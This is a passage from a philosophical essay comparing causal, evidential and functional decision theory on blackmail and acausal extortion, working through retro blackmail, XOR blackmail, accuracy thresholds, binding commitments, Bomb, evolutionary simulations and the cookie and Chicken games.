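Choosing policies is not enough if the agent still reasons causally about its choices. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a variant, retro blackmail, in which the researcher has a copy of the agent's original source code. After the theft, but before the researcher decides about the virus, the agent can rewrite itself to refuse. The researcher knows this and takes it into account.

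A CDT agent declines the rewrite because the researcher is working from the stolen code, and nothing the agent does now can affect what that code does in a simulation. If the simulated agent rewrites itself, the researcher won't release the virus, whatever the real agent does. If it doesn't, the researcher will release the virus, and the real agent would rather be able to pay $100 million than lose $150 million. A CDT agent that is certain its simulated counterpart will decline the rewrite would even pay $49 million to prevent its own. A version of CDT that chooses whole policies still pays the researcher, since it too treats the simulation as independent of its choice.

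An FDT or UDT agent sees that the simulated agent is running the same procedure on the same problem. If the real agent decides to refuse, the simulated one does too, and the researcher finds that the virus would earn nothing.

The second feature that looked dangerous is that an FDT agent's decision depends on what a distant extorter would do, which gives the extorter a reason to take an interest in the agent. But the extorter's forecast also depends on the agent's decision, so it reflects a refusal without any message being sent, even if the extorter obtained its model of the agent long ago. The forecast reflects a CDT agent's willingness to give in just as reliably.

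A disposition to refuse helps only if the extorter bases its prediction on the agent itself. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) distinguishes predictors who model a person's decision function from predictors who sort people into categories and go by what earlier members of each category did. FDT applies most clearly to the first kind. Its advice about the second kind is uncertain, because the earlier people had decision functions too, and it is unclear whether an FDT agent should imagine their choices changing along with its own. If an extorter threatens every shopkeeper in a town because shopkeepers there usually pay, one shopkeeper's resolve makes no difference to the forecast unless that shopkeeper's reasoning really is shared with the others.

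### Refusing without an outside device

People who want others to believe they will refuse to pay often try to make paying impossible, for example by signing a contract or handing control of the money to someone else. The essay *Quantum suicide, decision theory, and the multiverse* considers several ways to stop oneself from giving in to a blackmailer, including a physical mechanism, hypnosis, a belief that the gods will send anyone who gives in to hell, and wholehearted adoption of FDT. All of them deter the blackmailer equally well if the person definitely won't give in.

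Even if binding oneself in advance is as effective as following FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it takes foresight and often money, and has to be done separately for each danger. An FDT agent acts as it would have bound itself to act, including in situations it never anticipated. It also has an answer to retro blackmail, where the CDT agent turns down a free device for binding itself.

The refusal would not deter blackmailers if the agent could drop it at the last minute. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore ask whether an FDT agent holding the blackmail letter would want to become a CDT agent just long enough to pay. It would not, because it treats that switch as an output of its decision function. If FDT agents were prone to switching, blackmailers would foresee it and send them more letters. An extorter therefore can't count on the agent abandoning its plan once the letter has arrived,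 even though keeping to the plan at that point looked like a way to be trapped.

The same steadfastness makes promises believable. In a problem from Derek Parfit, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. CDT and EDT agents know that they would see no reason to pay once safe, so they cannot sincerely promise to, and the driver usually leaves them behind. An FDT agent would pay, so it can expect a lift. In both problems, the agent has to do something that looks pointless at the time, after someone else has already acted on a prediction of whether it would.

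It is less clear that people can be steadfast in this way. In the MIRI exchange, Soares claims to be able to act as if already committed, without any mental ritual, and credits an evolved ability to keep promises. The exchange compares this to a New Year's resolution, which works only for people who see that giving in today means giving in tomorrow. Soares accepts that some people may lack the willpower. A competent extorter would notice this, so believing in FDT would not protect them. An agent that follows the theory can refuse without an outside device, but a person who merely approves of it may still need the contract.

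The correspondent's deeper objection is that FDT may well be the best policy to have had, but someone who cares only about their own life from now on should do whatever is best given the news they have just heard. Soares replies that anyone who can commit themselves should commit now to acting like an FDT agent in every problem that begins in the future. He concedes that no argument would move a true CDT agent on problems that have already begun, because CDT is internally consistent. He is appealing to people who have not yet settled on a theory and who find it absurd to lose money to a retro blackmailer. Critics such as Schwarz find it more absurd to refuse once the threat is real, and call the refusal irrational.

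### When the extorter makes mistakes

Real predictors make mistakes, so a defender of refusal has to say how accurate the prediction must be. Let p be the probability that the extorter predicts the target correctly, whatever the target's policy. The extorter is responsive and threatens whenever it predicts payment.

A target whose policy is to pay receives a threat with probability p and loses c each time. The rest of the time, the extorter mistakes it for a refuser and leaves it alone. Its average loss is therefore pc. A target whose policy is to refuse receives a threat only when the extorter is wrong, which has probability 1 − p, but it then suffers the full harm. Its average loss is (1 − p)d. Refusing is better when

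(1 − p)d < pc, which is to say when p > d/(c + d).

With c = 1 and d = 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.909.

| Accuracy p | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from paying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 | refuse |
| 10/11 | 0.91 | 0.91 | either |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | pay |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | pay |

In the second row, the extorter threatens a refuser in five cases out of a hundred, and the refuser loses 10 each time. A CDT agent would pay in any of those five cases and would consider refusing a mistake. The refuser accepts these losses because the extorter leaves it alone in the other 95 cases, in each of which a payer would have lost 1.

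How accurate the extorter must be for refusal to be the better choice depends on the stakes. In the blackmail example in Schwarz's essay, Donald must either pay Stormy or let a damaging secret come out. If paying is a loss of 1 and exposure a loss of 9, refusing is better once Stormy's accuracy is above 0.9. If the harm is 10,000 times the price, refusing is better only if she is right more than about 99.99% of the time. Refusal is therefore hardest to justify against the worst threats, unless the extorter's predictions are almost perfect.

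The earlier threshold for mechanical blackmail, an error rate of c/d, is slightly different because it assumes the blackmailer never mistakes a payer for a refuser. In the running example, that threshold is 10%, compared with about 9.1% when mistakes go both ways. With the dollar figures from mechanical blackmail, the two thresholds are practically the same.

These standards are demanding, but the extorter may have to meet one too. In mechanical blackmail, a successful threat brings the blackmailer $1,000 and a failed one costs her $1,000,000, so she should run the program only if she is at least 99.9% sure of the money. Suppose that before making her prediction she thinks the target equally likely to be a payer or a refuser. Her confidence in a forecast of payment then equals her accuracy, p, which must exceed the 99.9% threshold, d/(c + d). The target does better to refuse above that same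 threshold, so if the blackmailer predicts well enough to make the threat worthwhile, the target should refuse.

This match depends on the threat hurting both sides equally. Pressing the button costs Alice only $500, so she profits from demanding $1,000 of Bob whenever she is more than one-third sure that he will pay. If she predicts him with 90% accuracy, Bob should pay under FDT. The match also fails if most people pay, because a blackmailer can then be confident of payment without a good model of the particular target, and FDT agents would suffer as a result.

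An agent that follows FDT refuses extorters who can predict its refusal but pays many of those who can't, so FDT does not amount to a rule against paying extorters.

### XOR blackmail

EDT agents connect their choices to predictions as well, and one might expect them to gain the same protection. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use XOR blackmail to show that they connect too much. The honest predictor of that problem asks a homeowner for $1,000, and sends the letter only if the house is free of termites and she will pay, or has termites and she will not. If the predictor never errs, the homeowner's policy leads to these results:

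| State of the house | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| No termites | letter, loses $1,000 | no letter, loses nothing |

The homeowner's policy doesn't affect whether the house has termites, only whether the letter arrives when it does or when it doesn't. A homeowner whose policy is to pay gets the letter when there are no termites, and loses $1,000. An EDT agent pays anyway, because once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that the house has no termites.

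A policy of paying can lose far more than a policy of refusing. In the original version, from Soares and Fallenstein, the bad news is a corporate scandal that would cost an investing AI system $150 million, and the system assigns it a probability of 0.4%. The researcher asks for $100 million. A policy of refusing loses $0.6 million on average, all from the scandal. A policy of paying loses $100.2 million on average, because it adds a $100 million payment in the 99.6% of cases in which there is no scandal and the letter comes.

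The tickle defense, a standard reply from defenders of EDT to examples of this kind, does not work here. It holds that an agent that knows its own inclinations well enough already has whatever information its act would reveal. A smoker who has noticed the craving, for instance, learns nothing more about the lesion by lighting up. But the homeowner could know herself perfectly and still, with the letter in her hand, regard paying as a sign that the house is sound and refusing as a sign that it is infested.

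EDT has the same trouble with imperfect predictors. In the MIRI exchange, Soares says that the problem works at 99% accuracy and, if termites cost enough compared with the payment, probably even at 51%. For example, if termites are as likely as not beforehand, a letter from a 51% accurate predictor leaves their probability at 49% for a homeowner who pays and 51% for one who refuses. To an EDT agent, that difference of two percentage points is worth $20,000, far more than the $1,000 requested.

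CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose each has termites in its house and has received the letter. The CDT agent thinks that if it had paid, it would still have the letter and the termites, and would have lost $1,000. The FDT agent thinks that if it were the kind of agent that pays, the letter would not have come, though the house would still have termites.

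In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), Isaacs and Levinstein explain why a case like XOR blackmail, where FDT and EDT disagree, is needed. The philosopher David Lewis accused EDT of "managing the news", which means choosing acts for what they indicate. Isaacs and Levinstein think the accusation is right, but that Newcomb's problem, which Lewis relied on, does not prove it because FDT agrees with EDT there.

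This case is limited as evidence about extortion, though. In LessWrong's *Termite dilemma*, which renames the problem, Yudkowsky objects that it is not blackmail in the usual sense. The predictor did not put the termites there and does not threaten to. The case is still relevant to imagined extorters whose behavior is only correlated with the agent's own. An FDT agent is safe from them because it first checks whether the harm depends on its decision.

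### Unsent threats

The argument also applies to acausal extortion, although the blackmailers in these examples send letters or viruses. A target that works out for itself what an extorter wants is in much the same position as one that has just opened a letter. Its policy can be to refuse whenever it makes that discovery. A responsive extorter deciding whether to punish refusers will then foresee that punishing them would gain it nothing. The wiki article *Roko's basilisk* is consistent with this. It grants that some decision theories allow agents to follow through on acausal threats but denies that this makes the theories open to blackmail.

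In the defenders' examples, FDT does clearly better than CDT when threats are received, but this advantage does not extend to acausal extortion, where the threat is never sent. A CDT agent pays when a letter arrives but ignores threats that never reach it, and a responsive extorter can predict this too. Against such an extorter, neither a CDT agent nor an FDT agent loses anything to acausal extortion.

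Every extorter in these examples is also responsive, meaning that it holds back when it foresees a refusal. The blackmailer with the program does so to avoid incriminating herself, and the researcher with the virus does so because of strong risk aversion. Better prediction therefore favors refusing here, but it favors complying against an extorter that harms everyone it expects to refuse. If the blackmailer ran her program whatever she predicted, an FDT agent would lose $1,000,000 by refusing and $1,000 by paying, so it would pay, by the same reasoning that makes it refuse in mechanical blackmail.

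## The case for causal decision theory

A CDT agent ignores threats that nobody sends, and an extorter with a good model of the agent can foresee this. The agent's weakness is that it pays ordinary blackmailers and so attracts demands. Some defenders of CDT reply that paying a blackmailer can be the right choice, even for someone who would have been better off with a reputation for refusing. Others point out that a CDT agent can acquire such a reputation by causal means, and so doesn't need a theory that makes it worry about extorters it has only imagined.

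### Paying a dollar to avoid ruin

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone with a ruinous secret who can keep it quiet for good by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay but not infallible, so even someone determined to refuse may get a demand. The victim is certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing would not discourage future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. An FDT agent refuses because blackmailers rarely approach people who refuse. "How is that even relevant?" Schwarz asks. The victim has already received the demand and can't change that.

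Schwarz grants that a disposition to refuse blackmail can be valuable. If Stormy knew that Donald would rather see them both exposed than pay, she would leave him alone. But once she has made her demand, refusing only harms Donald.

An FDT agent would usually pay the dollar too, so the $1 example is less damaging to FDT than it looks. By the accuracy threshold d/(c + d), someone who counts ruin as a loss of $1,000,000 should refuse only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million predictions. If the blackmailer is less accurate than that, both theories recommend paying, and no human blackmailer is nearly that accurate.

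Defenders of FDT reply that Schwarz is comparing the two agents in a situation that only the CDT agent faces. Schwarz answers that he meant a fallible blackmailer all along, so a few FDT agents do receive demands, and they do worse than the CDT agents who receive them. The LessWrong user dxu argues, much as Soares does, that the victim may exist only in the blackmailer's prediction. Schwarz says he is sure he is the real version of himself.

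### A bomb in plain view

The philosopher William MacAskill presents a higher-stakes case, Bomb, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box if and only if the simulation took the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted "right" and therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and knows that nobody will ever predict its choices again.

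CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death. It reasons that if its decision function outputs "left", the simulation almost certainly did the same, so the predictor left that box empty and the agent saves $100. A policy of taking the right box always loses $100, whereas a policy of taking the left box leads to death with probability 10⁻²⁴. The second policy looks better to any agent that values its life at less than $10²⁶.

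MacAskill thinks every decision theory should respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the best one. FDT violates it here, since the agent knows where the bomb is. MacAskill says a similar principle for near-certainty would serve as well, in case someone objects that nobody is ever completely certain of what an option will bring.

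The agent in Bomb is in the same position as a victim whose blackmailer has made a very rare mistake, although the predictor demands nothing. The agent can escape a terrible harm by paying only $100, and FDT tells it to refuse because of what the predictor would otherwise have done. Defenders of FDT reply that almost everyone with this policy finds the left box empty and keeps the $100. Some say the agent controls what happens to all these other versions of itself, but Schmied points out in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* that there is no reason to think the other versions exist. Defenders must therefore appeal to the policy's value before the prediction, and a CDT agent can agree about that value and still pay the $100.

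### Two meanings of "rational"

The two sides largely agree on the facts. A good predictor sends fewer threats to refusers, and a refuser who gets one anyway would do better to pay. They disagree about what "rational" applies to. Schwarz applies it to an act, given the agent's situation, while Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to a way of making decisions, judged by all the consequences of having it.

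*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* uses chess to illustrate how a decision theory can give the correct standard for judging acts without being a good method for choosing them. A player wins by checkmating the opponent's king, but someone who thinks only about checkmate plays badly and would do better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out early. MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between judging acts and judging agents when they say that FDT gets the most utility. A defender of CDT can accept that FDT agents are often richer and still hold that some of their acts are mistakes.

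There is also no neutral way to measure which theory does better. Schwarz concedes in his replies to comments that FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents when results are averaged over a whole population. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those problems arose. His test begins after a threat has been made, so it leaves out the threats that agents avoided because they would have refused to give in. The population average includes the benefit of avoiding those threats, so it favors the theory whose agents avoid them. Each side has picked a test that its own theory passes, and Schwarz admits that he can't prove his is better.

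Even the population average depends on the environment. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, but agents who would one-box in the original leave with $1,000, while two-boxers leave with $1,001,000. FDT's defenders call such cases unfair because the demon punishes a disposition that has nothing to do with the choice in front of the agent. Schwarz sees no difference in fairness between this demon and the one in the original problem. A commenter objects that people often reward trustworthiness, whereas vengeful demons are rare. But a similar case is easy to imagine for extortion, because an extorter who sends no messages has a motive to single out agents that might comply.

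Schwarz's other counterexample, Procreation, is even closer to acausal extortion. Someone knows that having children would make them miserable, and believes that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the father would probably have had none. An FDT agent therefore has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent stays childless and is happy. Defenders of FDT object that this CDT agent benefits from having a father who followed FDT, and would probably not exist if its father had followed CDT. This is a good objection to comparing how well the two agents fare, but the FDT agent still makes itself miserable to secure an existence it knows it already has.

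### Gauthier and Parfit

Philosophers debated this well before FDT. In the 1980s, David Gauthier defended constrained maximization. As Darwall summarizes it, a person who can make a mutually beneficial agreement in a prisoner's dilemma should keep it, and should otherwise maximize their own utility. People who accept this theory can make agreements that others can't, because their partners trust them. Gauthier concluded that accepting the theory is rational and that the theory is correct, so keeping the agreement is itself rational.

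Parfit (2001) rejects the second conclusion in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. He imagines two people on a desert island, each of whom can see the other's dispositions. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. The other becomes a threat-ignorer because that is the only way to stay free. The threatener then momentarily forgets this, demands a coconut, and threatens to blow them both up if refused. The threat-ignorer knows that the threat is real and refuses anyway. Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire the disposition, but that this doesn't make it rational to act on it.

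The threatener's lapse of memory, like the blackmailer's rare error in Schwarz's example, produces a case in which the disposition has failed to deter anyone and can now only do harm. Gauthier's 1984 theory was meant to show that carrying out a deterrent threat could be rational, as could keeping a promise, but his 1994 version covers only promises and similar assurances.

### Refusing by causal means

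If Parfit is right, a CDT agent has good reason to become a threat-ignorer while it still can. The simplest way is to change what it cares about. *On Functional Decision Theory* suggests giving Donald enough pride that he would rather see both himself and Stormy harmed than submit. In the running example, Donald loses 1 by paying and 10 by refusing, so he refuses if the humiliation of paying feels worse to him than losing another 9. Stormy can foresee this, so she leaves him alone. Schwarz would take a similar approach to building an agent for a world like ours, giving it CDT and a concern for what happens to other people.

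Defenders of FDT object that giving Donald pride changes the problem instead of solving it, since he originally cared only about money and exposure. They have a point if the question is what the original Donald should do. But anyone designing an agent, or raising a child, has some influence over what it will care about. Pride also doesn't make a CDT agent any more vulnerable to acausal extortion, because the agent still treats the harm from an unsent threat as independent of its act and finds complying even less attractive.

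An agent can also keep its preferences and bind itself. Following the philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Schwarz describes binding as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out a plan. When the time comes, the agent makes no decision, so Schwarz can say that a rational agent might end up refusing even though nobody could rationally decide to. Arntzenius and his coauthors think an ideally rational agent needs the capacity to bind itself. In a 2010 paper on binding, Christopher Meacham compares their view to the claim that rational agents need a capacity to randomize, which he considers clearly false. He also examined one of FDT's nearest academic relatives, a theory under which an agent does whatever it would have bound itself to do.

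CDT agents can get many of the benefits credited to FDT by binding themselves. Two CDT programs that can read each other's code can both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if each adopts the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to me, otherwise defect". Reading code is an ordinary causal process, so neither needs a theory of logical dependence. Likewise, a nervous job candidate can resolve before the interview to be bold, and that resolution causes the confident manner that impresses the interviewer.

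Schmied extends binding to every case by proposing that an agent make one "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The proposal renames what LessWrong writers call decision theory "commitment theory", the study of what it would have been good to bind oneself to. Schmied argues that the great commitment leads to the same choices as FDT, including the left box in Bomb, without the claim that burning to death is rational. An academic decision theorist could accept the commitment and still call the resulting acts irrational. In the comments on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, one reader objects to giving up the word "rational" so easily, because the aim was a theory on which one should always simply do what is rational. Schmied doesn't regard the proposal as the final truth, and thinks that LessWrong's original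 view is closer to correct.

For someone worried about acausal extortion, the great commitment covers too much. Before the coin toss, it would have been good to commit to paying the counterfactual mugger. It might also have been good to commit to appeasing a strict extorter, who spares only those who would pay even after an all-clear. An agent that makes the great commitment takes on these obligations along with the useful refusals, and so gives up much of the protection that CDT offered. A CDT agent that wants only to deter blackmailers should commit only to refusing threats it actually receives.

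### Retro blackmail

Even a narrow commitment has to come early enough to affect the prediction. In Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail case, it comes too late because the researcher with the virus is already working from the agent's stolen source code.

The agent's losses, in millions of dollars, depend on whether it and its simulated counterpart rewrite themselves to refuse:

| | Real agent rewrites itself | Real agent does not |
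|---|---|---|
| Simulated agent rewrites itself, so no virus | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated agent does not, so the virus comes | 150 | 100 |

The CDT agent can't influence which row it is in, so it never gains by rewriting itself and may lose an extra $50 million. It therefore leaves itself unchanged and pays the $100 million. An FDT agent compares only the top left and bottom right cells and rewrites itself.

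A chance to act before the theft wouldn't help the CDT agent. The researcher will consult the original code, and at any time after its creation the agent believes it can't influence what that code does in a simulation. Soares and Fallenstein attribute the problem to CDT's recommendations changing over time. Suppose an agent is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy, with 2 for each if both cooperate and 1 for each if both defect. Before the copying, a CDT agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy would inherit the change. If it misses this chance, it will choose to defect after the copying, even with the same preferences and another chance to rewrite itself, because changing itself would no longer change the copy.

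A commitment made on causal grounds therefore protects an agent only from predictions that the commitment can influence. This limits Schmied's claim that the great commitment amounts to FDT. A CDT agent that evaluates the commitment by its causal effects still pays a researcher who predicts its behavior from older code. Schmied sets this issue aside as a separate question about counterfactuals, and adds that it hardly matters for people, because nobody was predicting them closely enough before they made any commitment. That seems right for people, but it is less reassuring for a program, whose earlier versions may still be in storage.

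One could try to repair CDT by having the agent do whatever it would have committed to before the universe began. Such an agent would refuse the retro blackmailer, since a commitment made that early would have shaped the original code. But two civilizations that have never been in contact might write programs that reason alike, and no commitment by one program, however early, would causally affect the other. To account for that similarity, the agent needs to consider logical dependence, which CDT leaves out.

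### Extorters who predicted the agent long ago

The reasoning that makes a CDT agent pay in retro blackmail also protects it from acausal extortion. Suppose that a distant extorter modeled the agent before it bound itself, and harms those it expects to refuse. The agent can't influence that old prediction, so it has no reason to comply. A CDT agent that binds itself to act from now on as causal reasoning currently recommends would treat extorters as follows:

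| | Extorter's model predates the binding | Extorter models the agent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Received threat from a responsive extorter | pays | refuses, so threats rarely come |
| Unsent threat | ignores it | may comply, if refusing makes the harm likely enough |

The agent does well in the top right cell and is immune in the bottom left one. Fixing the top left cell would end that immunity, because an agent that refused the retro blackmailer by treating old predictions as dependent on its choice would also have to take old acausal extorters seriously. In the bottom right cell, any CDT agent able to rewrite itself is exposed to future predictors. It can avoid this by committing to refuse only threats that actually arrive, but if it expects somebody to model it later and harm refusers, it will judge that narrower commitment a mistake.

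A CDT agent that ignores an extorter can still be harmed. If the extorter predicted refusal and carries out the threat, the agent suffers the harm of 10. CDT guarantees only that the agent won't also pay. The agent would avoid the harm too if extorters gave up on targets they couldn't influence.

The immunity also depends on the certainty that Schwarz expressed in his answer to dxu. Suppose a CDT agent gives probability s to being the simulation inside the extorter's model, and cares about what happens to the original. If it is the simulation, complying causes the extorter to spare the original a loss of 10. If it is the original, complying loses it 1. It should therefore comply when 10s > 1 − s, or s > 1/11. An agent that thought itself equally likely to be either would comply. Most people can dismiss this possibility, since an extorter could predict them using a rough model that has no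 experiences or doubts about what it is. The possibility is harder to dismiss for an AI system that someone could run as an exact copy.

In other respects, CDT leaves the target with less to work out, because a CDT agent only has to ask whether its act will affect the extorter. An FDT agent has to decide whether the extorter's model is running the agent's own algorithm, and *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that this often has no definite answer. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the sign's meaning is also reversed there, and different algorithms if it isn't, but nothing in the machines themselves settles which is true. If MacAskill is right, an FDT agent's exposure to a distant extorter could depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

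### Whether competition favors FDT

Some defenders of FDT argue that it will spread regardless of what philosophers conclude, because agents that use it will end up with more resources. The ability to make binding commitments weakens this argument. If accepting a deal or resisting a threat is profitable on average, a CDT agent that foresees the situation can commit itself to doing so. An FDT agent has the advantage of not needing to foresee it. But it can profit from cooperating with a stranger on the spot only if the stranger's reasoning is linked to its own, and two agents can endorse the same theory while modeling a situation quite differently.

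Machine learning doesn't clearly favor FDT either. Under certain assumptions, some reinforcement learning methods can settle only on policies whose actions have the highest expected reward given that the program already follows the policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to take both boxes.

The most direct test so far is the computer simulation in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, by Noah Topper. Agents play a game repeatedly. In each generation, 1% of them reproduce, most likely the high scorers, and another 1% die, most likely the low scorers. A further 0.1% switch to a random type.

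The first game is a prisoner's dilemma among 10,000 agents. Mutual cooperation gives each player 7 and mutual defection gives each 4, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 1. A third of the agents always defect, which is how Topper represents CDT. Another third always cooperate, and the rest use FDT. Before each round, every player gets a signal about the opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate when the signal indicates another FDT agent and defect otherwise. In the first generation they average 6.8 points, against 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for cooperators, and they later dominate the population. They also take over when CDT agents start as about 90% of the population, although without random switching the proportions stay roughly where they started. When signals are right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defect and have no advantage.

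The second game is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The boxes hold 1,000 and 10,000, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. One-boxing earns 9,910 on average and two-boxing earns 1,100, so FDT agents quickly take over the population. When Topper chose the rewards and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT agents took over in three of six runs. In the third game, players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, and the population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

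These results confirm that FDT agents do well when others can read them and reward what they find. They are weaker evidence about CDT agents that can commit themselves in advance, because Topper's CDT agents can't. A CDT agent that could visibly commit itself before the predictor filled the boxes would take one box and earn as much as an FDT agent. The simulation also measures success by the population average, a measure that Schwarz had already conceded might favor FDT.

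None of the three games includes an extorter, and adding one would change the outcome in ways that depend on its behavior. FDT should spread if the extorters were responsive, sent their threats and predicted accurately enough for refusal to benefit the agents who refuse. It should also spread if there were a fixed number of silent extorters who predicted well and harmed everyone they expected to refuse, because FDT agents would comply and lose less than CDT agents. But if the extorters also had to compete and reproduce, those living among CDT agents would tend to die out, because they would use up resources on punishment and get nothing in return. Extorters living among compliant FDT agents could prosper.

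## Extorters who threaten whatever the target would do

In the examples given by defenders of UDT and FDT, every extorter would rather leave alone a target that would refuse. A resolute extorter threatens such targets anyway, so a policy of refusing does not deter it. Defenders therefore have to explain why resolute extorters would be rare, or why an agent should refuse them too. This is hard because an extorter that reasons as the target does may find equally good grounds for being resolute.

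### The cookie game

A LessWrong user illustrated the difficulty with a game between two TDT agents, treating TDT, UDT and FDT as one theory. Agent A has a cookie worth 1. Agent B has drafted a letter demanding the cookie and threatening to destroy the universe if A keeps it. B decides whether to send the letter, and then A decides whether to hand over the cookie. In the original game, both agents lose an infinite amount if the universe is destroyed. The table below shows the two policies the user considers for A. It uses a loss of 1,000 instead, because an infinite loss would outweigh everything else, however unlikely it was.

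| | A always keeps the cookie | A hands it over if the letter comes |
|---|---|---|
| B sends the letter | A −1,000, B −1,000 | A 0, B 1 |
| B does not send it | A 1, B 0 | A 1, B 0 |

If B follows CDT and can predict A perfectly, this is mechanical blackmail again, and the user agrees that A's best policy is to always keep the cookie.

A second TDT agent in B's place can reason about its own policy in the same way. Suppose B's policy is to send the letter whatever A would do. A must then choose between losing a cookie and losing 1,000, and if it adapts to B's policy, it hands over the cookie. B therefore seems to have as good a reason for always sending as A has for always refusing. To B, A's refusal looks like a threat that both will lose 1,000 unless B keeps the letter in the drawer. The user drew one decision tree in which B commits itself and A responds, and another in which A commits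 itself and B responds, and the two trees were the same except that the names were swapped.

The user then argues by contradiction. If A followed TDT and always refused, B would follow TDT and always send, because B faces the same tree. Both would lose 1,000, which is much worse than anything that could happen to A if it gave in. TDT picks the policy with the best results, so A would not always refuse under TDT. This doesn't show that A should give in, because some third policy might be better than always refusing or giving in, and the user had not worked out what two TDT agents would do.

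One reader replied that TDT agents resist blackmail by accepting the consequences when a blackmailer is serious, and so meet far fewer blackmailers. The user answered that an extorter could likewise send every letter it thinks of and accept the consequences when a target refuses. It would then meet fewer refusers, because everyone would know that refusing does not stop the letters.

### Two objections to the symmetry

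The proof works only if A's decision determines B's. Another reader objected that only an exact symmetry between the agents could guarantee this. Twins in a prisoner's dilemma must choose alike, but if one player's payoffs change slightly, the two face different problems, and the same procedure may give different answers. In this reader's view, TDT then provides no guidance on what to do.

The cookie game is not exactly symmetric. The two trees match only because a different agent moves first in each. In the table, neither agent moves first, and if B sends nothing, A keeps the cookie even when willing to give in, because A had it to begin with. Agents following the same procedure could therefore refuse when in A's position and not send the letter when in B's. Yudkowsky had this kind of equilibrium in mind in his 2010 reply to Roko.

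Nobody has shown that TDT leads to it, though. The same reader also objected that TDT is undefined for games like this one. Under TDT, an agent chooses the algorithm that brings it the most utility, but A's utility also depends on B's algorithm, so A has nothing definite to maximize until B's choice is specified. If we assume that B makes the best reply to whatever A chooses, A chooses to refuse and B sends nothing. If we instead assume that A makes the best reply to B, B chooses to send and A hands over the cookie. The result depends on which agent conditions on the other, and TDT does not specify which one should. The reader had heard people hope for an extension of TDT that would permit good trades and exclude blackmail, but knew of no real progress toward one.

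These objections defeat the proof, but the second also counts against the claim the proof was meant to refute. If TDT is undefined here, its defenders cannot say that it recommends refusing another TDT agent's threats.

### A driver who never swerves

A target that cannot work out what kind of extorter it faces can still assign a probability to each kind. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) does this for the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and if neither does, they crash. In the paper's version, one driver is a predictor who moves first, and the agent sees that move before making its own. The agent loses 10 in a crash, 1 if it swerves while the predictor drives on, and nothing if it drives on while the predictor swerves. These are the figures from the running example, with swerving corresponding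 to giving in and the crash to the threatened harm.

The predictor may be one of two types. The normal type foresees the agent's policy perfectly and responds in its own best interest, driving on if the agent would swerve and swerving otherwise. Macé and colleagues call the other type crazy, because it drives on regardless of the agent's policy. In extortion, the normal type corresponds to a responsive extorter and the crazy type to a resolute one.

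Let p be the prior probability that the predictor is resolute. A policy of never swerving loses nothing against a responsive predictor and 10 against a resolute one, so its expected utility is −10p. A policy of swerving when the predictor drives on always yields −1, because both types of predictor drive on against it. Swerving is better when p is greater than 1/10, which is again the threshold c/d.

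If p is 0.05, the agent should never swerve, since that policy loses 0.5 on average and swerving loses 1. Suppose the predictor then drives on. A responsive predictor would have foreseen the agent's policy and swerved, so the agent now knows for certain that this one is resolute and that driving on means a crash. An updateless agent still drives on and loses 10. Critics of FDT made the same complaint about Bomb, but there the policy fails once in a trillion trillion cases, whereas here it fails once in twenty.

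If p is 0.2, the agent should swerve, and it loses 1 every time. Four out of five of the predictors who drive on against it would have swerved for an agent that refused to swerve. They gain because the other fifth, who would drive on regardless, make swerving the agent's best policy, and they don't risk a crash with an agent that refuses.

Resolute predictors need not be fanatics. Macé and colleagues also count as crazy any predictor who drives on by mistake, or who wrongly expects the agent to swerve. If extorters are all responsive in intention but misread a refuser 15% of the time, the agent should yield, just as if 15% of them were resolute. The authors concede that a predictor who always drives on is quite unlikely in Chicken itself. They find it more plausible that somebody would commit to a bargaining position on grounds of fairness that the agent has never considered. (An agent that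 has not thought of the second type of predictor at all has a further problem, because its prior contains no p.)

The answer again depends on the agent's prior. Macé and colleagues give the deliberately unrealistic example of an agent that considers the two types equally likely. It would yield whenever the threatened harm was more than twice what it would lose by yielding. They suggest that a somewhat more realistic agent would estimate how often each type arises from the evolutionary processes that shape how other agents reason.

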